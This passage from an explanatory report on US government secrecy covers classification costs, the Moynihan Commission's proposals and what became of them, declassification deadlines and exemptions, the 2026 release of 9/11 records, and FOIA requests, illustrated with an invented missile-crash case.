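| Declassification | $103 million |
| Other items | $27 million |

Declassification received a little over half a cent of each dollar. ISOO considers this a false economy, because an agency that doesn't release its old secrets must keep paying to protect them.

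The total roughly doubled between 2008 and 2017, but some of the increase came from a change in which agencies ISOO included. Before 2013 the published totals left out the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Pentagon's large intelligence agencies, among them the National Security Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites. These are some of the most secretive bodies in the government, so the early totals omitted much of what an ordinary reader would expect them to cover. ISOO gave the agencies' combined share for 2016 as $2.38 billion out of $16.89 billion, which makes a fairer comparison possible:

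- with the intelligence agencies: from $8.64 billion in 2008 to $16.89 billion in 2016, a rise of 96 percent
- without them in either year: from $8.64 billion to $14.51 billion, a rise of 68 percent

Even the smaller rise is well above inflation for those years, but it may not all be real. In 2016 one category grew by 73 percent, or $1.8 billion, partly because one agency better understood which costs belonged in it. The figure for industry is also open to doubt because it comes from a sample of companies that volunteered.

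ISOO warned in its 2016 report that many of the expenses in the $18 billion total would continue even if the government abolished classification. An air base would still need a fence, and a payroll system would still need protection from hackers. Agencies told ISOO that they had trouble separating the cost of protecting secrets from the cost of protecting everything else.

The estimates also leave out secrecy's costs outside the security budget, such as the villagers' medical bills in the invented missile case. The published sum is best understood as a rough estimate of security spending, and the full cost of overclassification could be much higher or lower.

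ISOO no longer publishes a government-wide cost, but it still collects some of the data, and its fiscal 2024 report gives an example of how poor they are. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on security clearance investigations in fiscal 2021. The same agencies reported about $714 million for 2022. The reported total then fell to about $300 million in 2023 and rose to just over $983 million in 2024.

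If those figures are right, agencies cut their spending on investigations by four-fifths in two years and then restored much of it in the third. If they are wrong, some agencies probably changed how they accounted for the money, and actual spending may have barely changed. ISOO said it could not tell from the information it had whether the swings were real. A member of Congress could use the same figures to claim a large saving from 2021 to 2023 or a large increase from 2023 to 2024. Clearance investigations should be among the easier items to price, since an agency knows whom it is investigating. It is much harder to divide the cost of a secure network that carries both secrets and routine material.

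## What the Moynihan Commission proposed and what became of it

The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, commonly called the Moynihan Commission, estimated that protecting classified information cost more than $5.6 billion in 1995, excluding the CIA, which kept its figure secret. Congress had set up the Commission in April 1994 to find ways to classify less and thereby protect legitimate secrets better. It was the second body Congress had created to study government secrecy. The first, in the 1950s, complained that overclassification held back science, but it also wanted to punish journalists who published classified information. According to Moynihan, Congress never seriously considered the first body's proposals.

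*Managing Secrecy* (Relyea, 1998) lists the Commission's 12 members, chosen by President Clinton and the four party leaders in Congress. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democratic senator from New York, became chairman, and Larry Combest, a Republican congressman from Texas, vice chairman. The other two members of Congress were Jesse Helms, a conservative Republican senator, and Lee Hamilton, a senior House Democrat on foreign affairs. Clinton's choices included John Deutch, who ran the CIA during much of the Commission's work, and John Podesta, a White House aide. The rest were a former director of the spy satellite agency, a missile defense manager at Lockheed Martin, the Harvard political scientist Samuel Huntington, a former ambassador, a journalist, and an investment banker.

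All 12 commissioners approved the report, which made 16 recommendations and went to President Clinton and Congress on March 3, 1997. Their agreement is significant because several of them had spent years working with secrets. It may have been easier to reach because the main proposal, a draft statute, set out general principles and left the President to decide which kinds of information could be secret.

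### Secrecy as regulation

The *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* of the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy described secrecy as "a form of government regulation" whose extent and content the public cannot know. Moynihan took the idea partly from the German sociologist Max Weber, who thought bureaucracies keep secrets as naturally as they make rules.

Ordinary regulations were once hard to find too. In 1934 Erwin Griswold, who later argued the Pentagon Papers case for the government, published an article complaining that people could not find the federal rules that bound them. Moynihan (1997) recalled in *Testimony of Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan* that Congress created the Federal Register in 1935 to print those rules. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 then let citizens question rules and challenge them in court.

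If the Air Force proposed a ban on wells near its test range, the villagers in the invented missile case could read the proposal, object to it and perhaps sue. An official who classifies the crash report also restricts the villagers, because he decides what they may know about their own water, but they can't object to a restriction they have never heard of.

The comparison between secrecy and regulation is limited because the government can publish a speed limit but can't publish a secret and still keep it. But it can publish its rules for classifying information, ask for comments on them, and review each secret after a fixed time. The Commission called declassification a form of deregulation and thought it was badly overdue. More than 1.5 billion pages of records over 25 years old were still classified.

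The Commission also claimed that the government would keep its secrets better if it had fewer of them. Its members thought people had lost respect for the classification system. Loyal officials leaked classified information almost routinely to win policy disputes, and Helms complained that classified briefings for members of Congress repeated what was in that morning's newspapers. In 1956, a Pentagon committee had already warned that people were becoming careless with classified papers because there were so many of them.

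Moynihan asked whether there could really have been some 400,000 new secrets in 1995 that would each cause "exceptionally grave damage" if disclosed. There almost certainly were not, but the figure is weaker evidence than he implied, because only 21,871 of those Top Secret decisions were original. The other 374,244 were derivative, meaning they repeated existing secrets.

These examples show disrespect for the rules, but they don't show that cutting the number of secrets would reduce leaks. People probably take more care with a short list of secrets than with a long one. But an official who leaks to win an argument may leak a real secret as readily as a trivial one, and a spy will look for the real ones.

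### Venona

Moynihan's main example of harm from withholding was Venona, an Army project to decode Soviet messages about spying in the United States. The project began in 1943, and the codebreakers read their first message in December 1946. From 1948 the Army shared its results with the FBI, whose director, J. Edgar Hoover, kept most of them in his vault. The CIA learned of the project only in 1952. The Army and the FBI apparently didn't trust the agency with the secret because Communists had thoroughly infiltrated its wartime predecessor.

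President Truman may never have known either. Government historians Robert Louis Benson and Michael Warner found no definitive evidence that anyone told him. He kept denouncing the espionage charges against two former officials, Alger Hiss and Harry Dexter White, although both appeared under cover names in messages the Army had decoded before he left office. Hoover had sent one of Truman's confidants a list of supposed spies that included Hiss in May 1946. But the first name on the list was Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and Moynihan thought such wild accusations discredited the accurate ones.

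The Soviets, meanwhile, knew about the project. William Weisband, an American cipher clerk, told them about it in 1948, and the Soviet spy Kim Philby began receiving summaries of the translations after he joined the British mission in Washington in 1949. The Soviets changed their codes. Americans spent the following years arguing about spies without access to the evidence. Anti-communists suspected that some spies were still at large, while critics of the government's loyalty investigations wondered if the government was making scapegoats of the accused.

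The National Security Agency began releasing the messages in July 1995, and Moynihan gave the Commission some of the credit. If the harm began in 1948, when the FBI started keeping the results secret, official disclosure took 47 years.

Moynihan wondered what would have happened if the government had told the public in early 1949 to expect a Soviet atomic bomb soon, and had explained that Soviet scientists could have built one even without stolen plans. No one can say whether that would have calmed people or frightened them more. Benson and Warner thought continued secrecy was "not illogical" during the Korean War, when commanders would have valued any edge in codebreaking, even one that Moscow knew about.

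The failure to tell the President is much harder to defend, because briefing him would not have required publishing anything. Venona is therefore better evidence that officials hid secrets from each other than that they should have told the public sooner. It also fits poorly with the claim that secrets are better kept when there are fewer of them. Officials kept Venona from the CIA and perhaps from the President, and the Soviets still found out within about two years of the first decoded message.

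### The draft statute

The Commission wrote that, apart from nuclear information, secrets were "whatever anyone with a stamp decides to stamp secret." Its draft statute had six short sections.

Section 1 would have allowed classification only where there was a "demonstrable need" to protect information in the interests of national security, so as to keep secrets to an absolute minimum. The Commission hoped this would give officials grounds to refuse to classify information and help supervisors question decisions to classify it. When the idea became a bill, Relyea noted a weakness in the standard. The bill defined national security as national defense or foreign relations, which are both broad terms.

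Section 2 would have let the President set classification procedures but required him to publish them in the Federal Register and take public comments. It also called for funding a declassification program to run in parallel with classification. Presidents had mostly written their classification orders with the agencies in private. A senior official involved in one such effort told a House subcommittee in 1982 that the agencies had no institutional advocates for reform.

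Section 3 would have required officials to weigh the public benefit of disclosure against the need for secrecy. The executive order made them consider only the likely damage from release, which is the left side of the inequality *p* × *D* > *C*. Section 3 would have made them also consider *C*, what everyone else loses while the information stays secret. If they had significant doubt that the information needed protection, they could not have classified it.

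Section 4 would have limited classification to 10 years unless the agency recertified the information on the basis of current risks. After 30 years the agency would have had to release it unless it could show that release would harm a person or ongoing government activities. In the invented case, the Air Force would have to recertify the seeker flaw in 2036 and release it in 2056 unless it could show such harm. Because 2056 is five years later than the date the general chose, the public would gain mainly from the 10-year review, though by then the villagers would have been drinking from the wells for a decade.

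Section 5 would have barred anyone from reading the statute as authority to withhold information from Congress. Section 6 would have created a National Declassification Center, most logically at the National Archives, to coordinate releases across the government. The Commission wanted agencies to keep control over decisions about their own secrets, and agencies could have refused to send the center their most sensitive records.

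Other recommendations did not need a statute. The Commission asked the Director of Central Intelligence to define the scope of "sources and methods" protection, because agencies were using the phrase to classify almost anything they collected, including material from public sources. It also wanted people with clearances to be able to change agencies without a second investigation.

The Commission argued for a law rather than a better executive order because of what happened when orders changed. Since 1951 presidents had issued six orders, usually after the White House changed parties, and some officials who disliked an order waited for the next one. Agencies had not fully carried out the declassification rules in Jimmy Carter's 1978 order when Ronald Reagan cut them back in 1982. In September 1996 the Commission's staff looked at about 100 classified documents at the National Security Agency.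 Nearly every intelligence report among them still had a marking that Clinton's order had abolished the year before.

### The White House and the balancing test

Moynihan and Helms introduced the Government Secrecy Act in the Senate as S. 712 on May 7, 1997. Hamilton and Combest introduced an identical bill, H.R. 1546, in the House. The legislation had unusually broad support, and both parties' Senate leaders became cosponsors in March 1998. But the majority leader, Trent Lott, had his own doubts and thought that four other committees had legitimate concerns (Congressional Record, 1998).

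The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs rewrote the bill and approved it without dissent on June 17, 1998. Its version shortened the outer time limit to 25 years, with exceptions for extraordinary circumstances, and moved the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) into the Executive Office of the President with more power. The committee's report, *Government Secrecy Act of 1997* (1998), noted that classification decisions had risen by 62 percent in 1996, the first full fiscal year under Clinton's order, though counts from that period are unreliable.

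The most important part was the balancing test, which allowed officials to classify information only if the likely harm to national security outweighed the public interest in disclosure. The committee took its list of national security factors from Clinton's order and wrote the list of public interest factors itself. Officials would ask whether disclosure would help citizens hold the government to account, help prosecute crimes, help Congress do its work, or bring any other significant benefit. Only the last factor clearly covered a warning to people in physical danger, such as the villagers.

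On September 17, 1998, Berger (1998), Clinton's national security adviser, sent Hamilton six objections to the bill. The bill would have required a written certification to the President for each original classification decision set to last longer than 10 years. Officials were setting more than half of their decisions to last that long, and Berger predicted that the requirement would take a huge new bureaucracy. He also opposed detailed written justifications for every decision and a review board made up entirely of non-government members.

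Berger's main objection was to the balancing test, which he said "must be eliminated." Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), an agency can withhold a properly classified record, and a judge can review whether it was properly classified. If the law required officials to weigh the public interest, a judge could also review whether they had done so. One section of the bill ruled out judicial review, but another amended FOIA to match the new standard. Berger had read the bill correctly, since the committee wrote in its report that courts would be able to examine the balancing in FOIA cases.

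The sponsors could hardly give up the test, because without it the bill changed little. FAS observed that the rest of the original version largely copied Clinton's order. Hamilton replied on October 2 that removing the test would gut the bill, and that "secrecy reform is dead in the current Congress." As a member of the Commission, Podesta had endorsed weighing the public benefit, and he was by then Clinton's deputy chief of staff.

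Six days later, Moynihan (1998), in *Government Secrecy Reform Act*, told the Senate that the Intelligence Committee had not taken up the bill. He blamed the delay partly on the White House, which had answered late and with a new demand. Even if the demand was new, administration witnesses had already criticized the test at a hearing in March. Moynihan hoped to pass the bill early in the next Congress, but it never became law.

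### Whether Congress can write the rules

The executive branch's constitutional argument begins with the President's role as Commander in Chief. In 1988, in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, the Supreme Court said that his authority to classify information and control access to it "flows primarily from" the Constitution. He therefore doesn't need Congress's permission to keep secrets, and presidents had been writing the classification rules since 1940. On this view, Congress intrudes on his command if it legislates how he must weigh whether to keep information secret, and letting judges review his decisions intrudes further.

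The Commission replied that Congress and the president share the power. The Constitution gives Congress authority to make rules for the armed forces, and its only explicit mention of secrecy concerns Congress's own journals. In a 1952 opinion, Justice Robert Jackson described a "zone of twilight" in which both branches may have authority, and the Commission thought that classification might fall there. Congress had also legislated on secrets before, writing the law on nuclear information, ordering the protection of intelligence sources and methods in 1947, and setting standards in 1992 for releasing records on the assassination of John F. Kennedy.

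These precedents make it hard to argue that Congress has no power over classification, and the word "primarily" in *Egan* leaves room for another source of authority. But the precedents don't settle how far Congress may go. A law ordering the release of a current war plan would raise a much harder question than one requiring an agency to publish its procedures. The Commission tried to avoid that problem by leaving the details to the President.

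The balancing test came closer to intruding on the President's authority because it involved judges. Three groups that campaign against excessive secrecy, including FAS and the National Security Archive, answered Berger in a joint letter that Moynihan put in the record. They pointed out that Congress had already given judges a role in 1974, when it overrode President Ford's veto of a stronger FOIA. They also argued that no federal court would ever release national security information over the objection of a President or even the head of an agency, so judges would in practice be checking the work of mid-level officials.

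That answer makes the test less threatening, but it also suggests that judges would seldom order a release. The groups thought agencies would disclose information mainly because of the prospect of a lawsuit. They said the CIA disclosed the total intelligence budget in 1997 only when it had to defend the secrecy in court.

Another problem with the case for a statute is that Congress has sometimes used one to require more secrecy. The main example is the law that makes nuclear information automatically secret. The law on the Kennedy records had the opposite effect. The board that carried it out found that the government had needlessly classified countless important records, and most of the records it reviewed were released. A statute would make secrecy rules harder for a president to change, so it would help the public only if the rules were good.

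### What happened to each proposal

| Commission's proposal | Outcome | Date |
|---|---|---|
| A statute limiting secrecy to a demonstrable need | Not enacted; the first bill stalled | 1998 |
| Public comment on classification procedures | Not enacted | 1998 |
| Weighing the public benefit in every decision | The White House opposed it and the bill stalled | 1998 |
| No classification when there is significant doubt | In Obama's executive order, but courts can't enforce it | 2009 |
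| Limits of 10 and 30 years | Not enacted; executive orders set their own limits | 1998 |
| No use of the statute to withhold from Congress | Not enacted | 1998 |
| A National Declassification Center | Obama created it by executive order | 2009 |
| A public advisory panel on declassification | Congress created the Public Interest Declassification Board | 2000 |

Obama's order also has a weak form of the balancing test. Senior officials may declassify information that still meets the standard if the public interest outweighs the need to protect it, but only in exceptional cases. The order doesn't require anyone to consider the public interest when first making something secret.

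The Public Interest Declassification Board (PIDB) came from a bill that Moynihan introduced in October 1999. The board's *Looking Back and Moving Forward* (2018) traces its origin to one of the Commission's 16 recommendations. The President appoints five of the board's nine members, and the party leaders in Congress appoint the other four. Two people who had worked on the Commission later served on the board.

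Congress gave the board advisory powers. The National Archives' *Public Interest Declassification Board (PIDB)* lists the laws that have governed it since December 2000. The first law authorized $650,000, which Congress did not initially provide, and scheduled the board to expire after four years. Congress extended the board four times, let it lapse at the end of 2018, and revived it a year later with no end date. In 2007, Congress allowed the board to review records at a committee's request without waiting for the President to ask.

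Obama's order placed the National Declassification Center at the National Archives, as the Commission had wanted. But no statute protects the center, so a later president could close it without a vote in Congress. Like the center the Commission proposed, it leaves agencies in control of their own secrets, so it did not end referral.

The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 did not change the standard for classification and mostly pushed agencies to share more information with each other. In 2022 the White House began a review of the classification rules, but the review produced no new policy.

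A bipartisan group of senators tried again on May 10, 2023, introducing two bills that MeriTalk describes as a package. The larger one, the Classification Reform Act, opens with a statement of purpose that matches the one on Moynihan's bill almost word for word (U.S. Senate, 2023), but it differed on who should be in charge. According to Executive Gov (2023), the new bill would have made the Director of National Intelligence the "executive agent for classification and declassification." The Commission had wanted an office independent of the agencies that classify, and the director oversees many of them.

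The second bill, the Sensible Classification Act, was more modest. The office of Senator Cornyn, one of its sponsors, said it aimed to write classification authority into statute, streamline declassification and improve training. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence combined the two bills in its legislation, but only parts of the package survived negotiations with the House. Congress put many, but not all, of the smaller bill's proposals into the annual defense act, according to Federal News Network's *Lawmakers find room for classification reforms in compromise NDAA*. Cornyn's *Cornyn, Warner Bill to Reform Security Classification System Signed Into Law* (2023) was less precise, announcing on December 22 that the bill had become law. The defense act also let the PIDB hire up to 12 staff if it had the money, but did not set a new standard for what may be secret.

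Another bipartisan bill, the Classification Reform for Transparency Act, followed in 2024 and did not become law either. Lauren Harper, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in September 2026, wants Congress to build on it. She proposes a task force, led by ISOO, to define "damage to the national security" strictly. A strict definition would address the vagueness that Relyea saw in the 1997 bill, although the agencies on the task force would have reason to prefer a loose one.

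Harper also wants each agency to spend the equivalent of 10 percent of its classification costs on declassification, an idea that staff of the National Security Archive suggested in 2011. Based on the government's estimates for 2017, agencies would have had to spend about $1.84 billion in total, 18 times what they actually spent on declassification. An agency could reduce its required spending by reporting lower classification costs, and the reported costs are already hard to believe. To address this, Harper would require public audits with standard measures, which would have to be in place before the spending rule.

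Her last proposal goes further than the Commission did. Congress would double the National Archives' budget and let the Archives declassify other agencies' records in its custody once they are 25 years old. In the invented missile case, a reviewer there could release the CIA's paragraph in 2051 without sending it to the CIA. The reviewer might miss something a CIA officer would recognize as sensitive, and agencies cite this risk as a reason to keep control. But fewer secrets will still be dangerous after 25 years, and a single reviewer could finish a file that might otherwise pass between agencies for years.

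## How long secrets are supposed to last

Under Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (Obama, 2009), no information may remain classified indefinitely. An official sets an end date when first classifying the information, and a general deadline applies to old records even if nobody set a date or has opened the file since.

Secrecy ends automatically on a set date or at a set event, such as the end of a military operation. If neither is set, it usually lasts 10 years, or up to 25 for more sensitive information. Only information that would clearly reveal a human source or the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can be classified for more than 25 years from the start. An official may later extend a shorter term to as much as 25 years from the date of the document, but only if the information still meets the standard for classification.

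An old secret can also stay classified past its original end date when it appears in newer documents. Someone who copies it from a source document must keep the source's end date, but someone who works from a classification guide may be able to keep it secret for up to 25 years from the date of the new document. If a guide still lists the invented interceptor's seeker flaw in 2040, a memo written that year could stay secret until 2065, 14 years after the original crash report's end date.

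### A report written in March 2026

Suppose that in March 2026, two months before the interceptor crashed, another Air Force engineer wrote a Secret report warning that its fuel tank could split on impact. The report repeats a paragraph from the CIA. The engineer forgot to add an end date, so the general deadline applies. If the report has permanent historical value, the Air Force's part of it loses its classification on December 31 of the 25th year, whether or not anyone has reviewed it. Each exemption moves the date:

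| Exemptions the Air Force obtains | Latest date for the end of secrecy |
|---|---|
| None | December 31, 2051 |
| At 25 years | December 31, 2076 |
| At 25 and 50 years | December 31, 2101 |
| At 25, 50 and 75 years | A later date or event approved by the appeals panel |

The first date can be pushed back even without an exemption. If the Air Force keeps the report in a block of related files, nothing in the block is due for release until 25 years after its newest record. A block can span 10 years, so a paper added in early 2036 would delay the release of the tank warning to the end of 2061. An agency may also take up to five more years when records are in a form difficult or costly to review, and up to three years after discovering records it had overlooked.

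### The nine exemptions

To keep information secret beyond 25 years, an agency head must find that its release would "clearly and demonstrably" be expected to do at least one of the following:

1. reveal an intelligence source or a relationship with a foreign intelligence service, or weaken an intelligence method that is in use, available for use or under development
2. help someone develop, produce or use weapons of mass destruction
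3. impair American codes or codebreaking
4. impair the use of state-of-the-art technology in an American weapon
5. reveal war plans still in effect, or parts of old plans that current ones still contain
6. seriously harm relations with a foreign government or current diplomacy
7. make it harder to protect the President, the Vice President and others under guard
8. seriously impair current emergency plans, or reveal current weaknesses in systems, installations or infrastructure
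9. violate a statute, treaty or international agreement that doesn't allow release at 25 years

This test is stricter than the one for classifying information. In 2026 an official only has to expect damage to national security. In 2051 the Air Force will have to show that the tank's weakness fits one of these nine categories, most of which concern something still in use. The weakness probably won't qualify if the Air Force has retired the interceptor by then, but if the interceptor is still in service, the Air Force could call the tank a current weakness under the eighth category. The first category is easier to interpret broadly, because an agency can argue that a very old intelligence method is still "available for use".

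The Air Force would have to propose the exemption to the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) by the end of 2050, a year before the deadline, and give its reasons and a new end date. The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) can refuse the exemption or choose an earlier date. If the Air Force appeals to the President, the information stays secret until the President decides.

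Agencies don't have to make this case for every document. According to the National Archives' *Exemptions from Automatic Declassification*, they can use approved classification guides to help apply exemptions. They can also propose to exempt a whole series of files if its contents almost always fall into the nine categories. This saves a lot of work, but it can also keep a harmless report secret because of the other files in its series.

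After 50 years, the exemptions cover only human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, although an agency may propose others in "extraordinary cases". After 75 years, the panel must formally approve any further exemption.

The White House's *21st Century Government* described the limits on exempted records as "enforceable deadlines", but the order gives outsiders no right to enforce them in court, so enforcement depends on executive branch officials. The ban on indefinite secrecy requires every secret to have an end date, but with the panel's approval that date can be more than 75 years away.

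### What a referral adds

The CIA's paragraph in the March report has a different deadline. Before the end of 2051, the Air Force must identify any information from other agencies that might qualify for an exemption. The National Declassification Center then refers the paragraph to the CIA, which has one year to decide. If the CIA misses that deadline, its information is automatically declassified. The limit is three years when the referral comes from an agency's own central review facility.

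If the Center sent the paragraph on the last day of 2051, the CIA would have until the end of 2052. But the Center sets its own schedule, and the order sets no deadline for the referral. If the Center waited until the end of 2056, the CIA would have until the end of 2057. Referrals made one after another can add more time. Three agencies that each took the full year would need three years, or nine under the longer limit.

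The penalty for missing the deadline is sensible because it stops an agency from keeping its information secret just by doing nothing. But the agency can still reply on time and claim an exemption. The one-year and three-year limits also don't apply when a villager requests the report under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) or through mandatory declassification review (MDR). The order still requires the Air Force to refer the CIA's paragraph to the CIA, but sets no deadline for the reply. These gaps help explain how releases can stall for decades despite a one-year limit.

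### Records the 25-year rule does not reach

The 25-year deadline does not apply to the two categories of nuclear secrets, Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data, because they fall under the Atomic Energy Act. In the 1990s, Energy Department officials told the Moynihan Commission that the act was the basis for 80 to 90 percent of the department's classification decisions. According to the Commission's report, critics complained that this separate system denied people reasonable access to information about environmental hazards from nuclear work.

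Several studies that the department itself commissioned proposed abolishing the Formerly Restricted Data category, arguing that the government could protect the information under its other rules. The Commission thought any meaningful change would need legislation.

The deadline also doesn't cover records without permanent historical value, which can stay classified until their scheduled destruction, or longer if the agency still needs them for its work. This exception may be reasonable for parking permits, but routine files can also contain the best evidence of a local harm. Suppose a contractor's pump logs show how much propellant reached the village's wells. The Air Force could classify the logs and destroy them on schedule without breaking any rule, and the villagers would never see them.

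### Release by default or only after review

Under the 25-year rule, secrecy ends unless an agency acts to continue it. Presidents have not always set the default that way. Richard Nixon, Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan each chose a different arrangement in their executive orders:

| President and year | How secrecy ended |
|---|---|
| Nixon, 1972 | By default after 6 to 10 years, depending on the level; most exempted new secrets by default after 30 years |
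| Carter, 1978 | By default within 6 years for most new secrets; permanent records still secret at 20 years needed a review |
| Reagan, 1982 | Only after review, unless an official had set an end date |
| Clinton, 1995 | By default at 25 years for permanent records, with exemptions |
| George W. Bush, 2003 | The same default, but with a later starting date |
| Obama, 2009 | The same default, with further deadlines at 50 and 75 years |

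These changes can't be explained by changes in what the government was protecting. The Moynihan Commission compared Carter's order with Reagan's and Clinton's and found only slight differences in the kinds of information that officials could classify. Yet Reagan removed the requirement for an end date. How long a secret lasted was therefore partly a political choice, and a new president could reverse it. The 30-year deadline in Nixon's order would first have taken effect for new secrets at the end of 2002, but Carter replaced the order after six years.

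Clinton's order gave agencies until 2000 to prepare their oldest records for automatic declassification. Bush's 2003 order kept this requirement but moved the deadline to the end of 2006 and, according to David (2013), added four grounds for delay to the three already in force. In *Two Steps Forward, One Step Back*, David (2007) credited Clinton with creating the first process for quickly opening huge numbers of records, some dating back to World War II. He considered the results mixed, but agencies were finally reviewing records that had spent years in vaults and declassifying a fairly large share of them.

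A required review can catch an old file that still names a living informant, which nobody would notice if the file opened automatically. Exemptions from automatic release exist partly to prevent that, but they work only if someone looks at the file in time. Requiring a review has a worse weakness, because files stay secret if the agency never gets around to reviewing them. Automatic release gives agencies a reason to start reviewing before the deadline, and the Moynihan Commission's proposed 10-year limit would have given them that reason much sooner.

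### Declassified but not published

Even if the March report loses its classification on December 31, 2051, it could still be in a locked Air Force storage room, stamped Secret. The order requires someone to mark it as declassified before releasing it. Archivists may also have to receive the file, arrange it and describe it in a catalog before anyone outside the government can find it. Obama's order told agencies to organize their records so they could release them upon declassification, but only "to the extent practicable".

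A reviewer must also black out anything that other laws protect. If the report lists workers who became ill from the propellant, the Privacy Act or a FOIA exemption may protect their names, but that doesn't justify withholding the name of the chemical.

Obama's order told the Archivist to consider researchers' interest and the likelihood of declassification when deciding which records the National Archives should process first. That is a reasonable way to use limited staff, but researchers probably won't ask for a report on a fuel tank if they don't know the report warned of a danger to someone's water.

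Declassification may not be final while a record remains unpublished. An agency can reclassify information after someone requests it, provided that the information still meets the standard for classification and a senior official takes part in or directs the decision for each document. Reclassification is harder after an official release, because the agency head must approve it in writing and the agency must be able to recover the information without drawing undue attention to it.

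### The 9/11 Commission's records

The records of the 9/11 Commission are a hard test of these rules because they combine sensitive intelligence with unusually strong public interest. The Commission produced 17 interview transcripts and a 7,000-word summary of what the President's Daily Brief had reported about al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden and Afghanistan in the three years before the attacks. It wanted the government to release its records as fully as possible, but the summary and many of the interviews were still secret more than 20 years later.

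The Public Interest Declassification Board (PIDB) focused on the summary of the briefs because reviewing all the underlying briefs would have involved many sensitive records from several agencies. The summary could also help people identify individual briefs to request, according to *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records*, a post on the board's blog (brogers, 2026). In 2022, the board appealed to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) to review the summary. That November, the government released a redacted record of the 9/11 Commission's interview with George W. Bush and Dick Cheney, but the summary stayed secret.

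In its report for 2025, the Public Interest Declassification Board warned that important 9/11 records would soon reach their 25-year deadlines. With the 25th anniversary of the attacks approaching, it wrote to President Trump on June 30, 2026, and the National Security Council directed the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel to review the records. The panel was still working on them on September 1.

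On September 11, 2026, the government released the summary and interviews with Condoleezza Rice, Samuel Berger, Richard Clarke, George Tenet and Michael Scheuer, who had run the CIA's bin Laden unit. In *Long-Sought 9/11 Records Now Declassified and Available to the Public* (2026), the Public Interest Declassification Board credited its 2022 appeal for the release of the summary. The board's list of important interviews also included those with Bill Clinton and Al Gore, which were not among the five released.

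The CIA released 71 items from the daily briefs on the same day and described this as its largest release of such material about the 9/11 attacks. CBS News' *CIA declassifies dozens of never-before-seen intelligence reports related to 9/11* reports that nearly all had redactions and two were already public. Some redactions may protect informants or foreign intelligence services, which the first exemption covers, but readers can't check that from the blacked-out pages.

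The government released these records on an anniversary chosen for its symbolism, some before their legal deadlines and others after. *CIA releases dozens of presidential daily briefs on Bin Laden* (Kinnard, 2026) reports that the Commission worked from 2002 to 2004, so under the 25-year rule its own records would be due between the end of 2027 and the end of 2029. Briefs from 2001 were due at the end of 2026. The oldest brief in the CIA's release, from February 1998, should have opened at the end of 2023 unless an exemption or permitted delay applied.

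The summary came out about four years after the board's appeal, but only 73 days after its letter to Trump. The panel may have done much of the work before the letter arrived, so the dates don't prove that the White House's attention led to the release. But they fit that explanation better than they fit the 25-year rule forcing it.

One of the briefs also shows that a record's release date is a poor measure of when the public learned its contents. On September 10, 1998, the CIA warned that extremists "may fly an explosive-packed airplane into a US city", though it had no conclusive information about bin Laden's plans. CBS News says the Commission apparently referred to this brief in its July 2004 final report. Counting from the day of the attacks, the public and official lags for the substance of the warning were both just under three years, while the brief itself came out after 25 years.

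The board has said that other 9/11 records still deserve review. On September 16, its members discussed the release and what to do next (brogers, 2026, *PIDB Executive Session held on September 16, 2026*). The summary of their November 10 meeting, also by brogers, doesn't mention the 9/11 records.

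## Asking for records through FOIA and declassification review

People can request a secret record before the 25-year deadline. In the invented missile case, a villager could request the crash report the day after the general classified it, through either the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) or mandatory declassification review (MDR). FOIA is a statute, so she can take a refusal to court. MDR comes from the president's executive order, and her last appeal goes to a panel of government officials. People also use both routes to request records far more than 25 years old that agencies exempted from release or never finished reviewing.

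### A FOIA request, step by step

Suppose that in June 2026 the villager asks the Air Force for records about chemicals that entered the ground near the test range. Under the statute, in govinfo's *Title 5*, she only has to describe the records reasonably well and follow the agency's published rules. She can file the request without a lawyer, without giving a reason, and without knowing that a crash report exists.

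The Air Force has 20 working days to decide whether to comply. It may take 10 more in unusual circumstances, such as when it must consult another agency. If it agrees, it must hand over the records "promptly", which has no fixed meaning. The villager can ask for faster handling if delay could pose an imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. A poisoned well might qualify, but she would have to certify the danger, which she may only suspect.

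When the Air Force finds the crash report, it will probably cite Exemption 1 for the flaw in the missile's seeker. This exemption covers information that an executive order allows officials to keep secret and that they have "in fact properly classified", so a Secret stamp isn't enough. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. Agencies use it for Restricted Data and for intelligence sources and methods. It gives them stronger grounds for withholding records because they only have to show that the statute applies, without predicting any harm.

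The Air Force must still release whatever it can reasonably separate from the secrets. The paragraph about the spill is unclassified, so the villagers could learn the name of the chemical within weeks, while the seeker flaw stays secret until 2051.

If the existence of the records were classified, the Air Force could refuse to confirm or deny that it had any. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. If an agency refused to answer only when it had records, each refusal would reveal that they existed, so it has to give the same answer when it has none. That makes sense when someone asks whether a particular foreign official was an informant. But it also leaves honest requesters unable to tell whether there are any records worth pursuing.

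After a refusal, the villager has at least 90 days to appeal to the head of the agency, who has 20 working days to decide. If the agency misses either of its deadlines, she can sue right away. The judge considers the case afresh, may read the records in private, and must make the agency justify its refusal. The court can order the government to pay her legal costs if she wins or if her lawsuit prompts the agency to change its position.

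### Why judges seldom overrule an agency

Judges rarely use those powers to release classified information. In *Wolf v. CIA* (2007), the federal appeals court in Washington said that an agency's justification is enough if it appears "logical" or "plausible". An official can meet that test with a sworn statement describing how release might cause damage, even if the judge thinks the damage is unlikely.

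Judges have respectable reasons for this deference. A judge sees one record at a time, has no intelligence staff to explain how it fits with others, and can't undo a mistaken release. But only the agency knows what the record contains, so the requester can't rebut the agency's claims about it. Reading the record in private would help the judge test those claims, and the statute permits this but doesn't require it.

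A lawsuit can still be useful because a judge can set a timetable for handling the request. The agency's lawyers then have to decide which secrets they want to defend in court.

### How long FOIA takes

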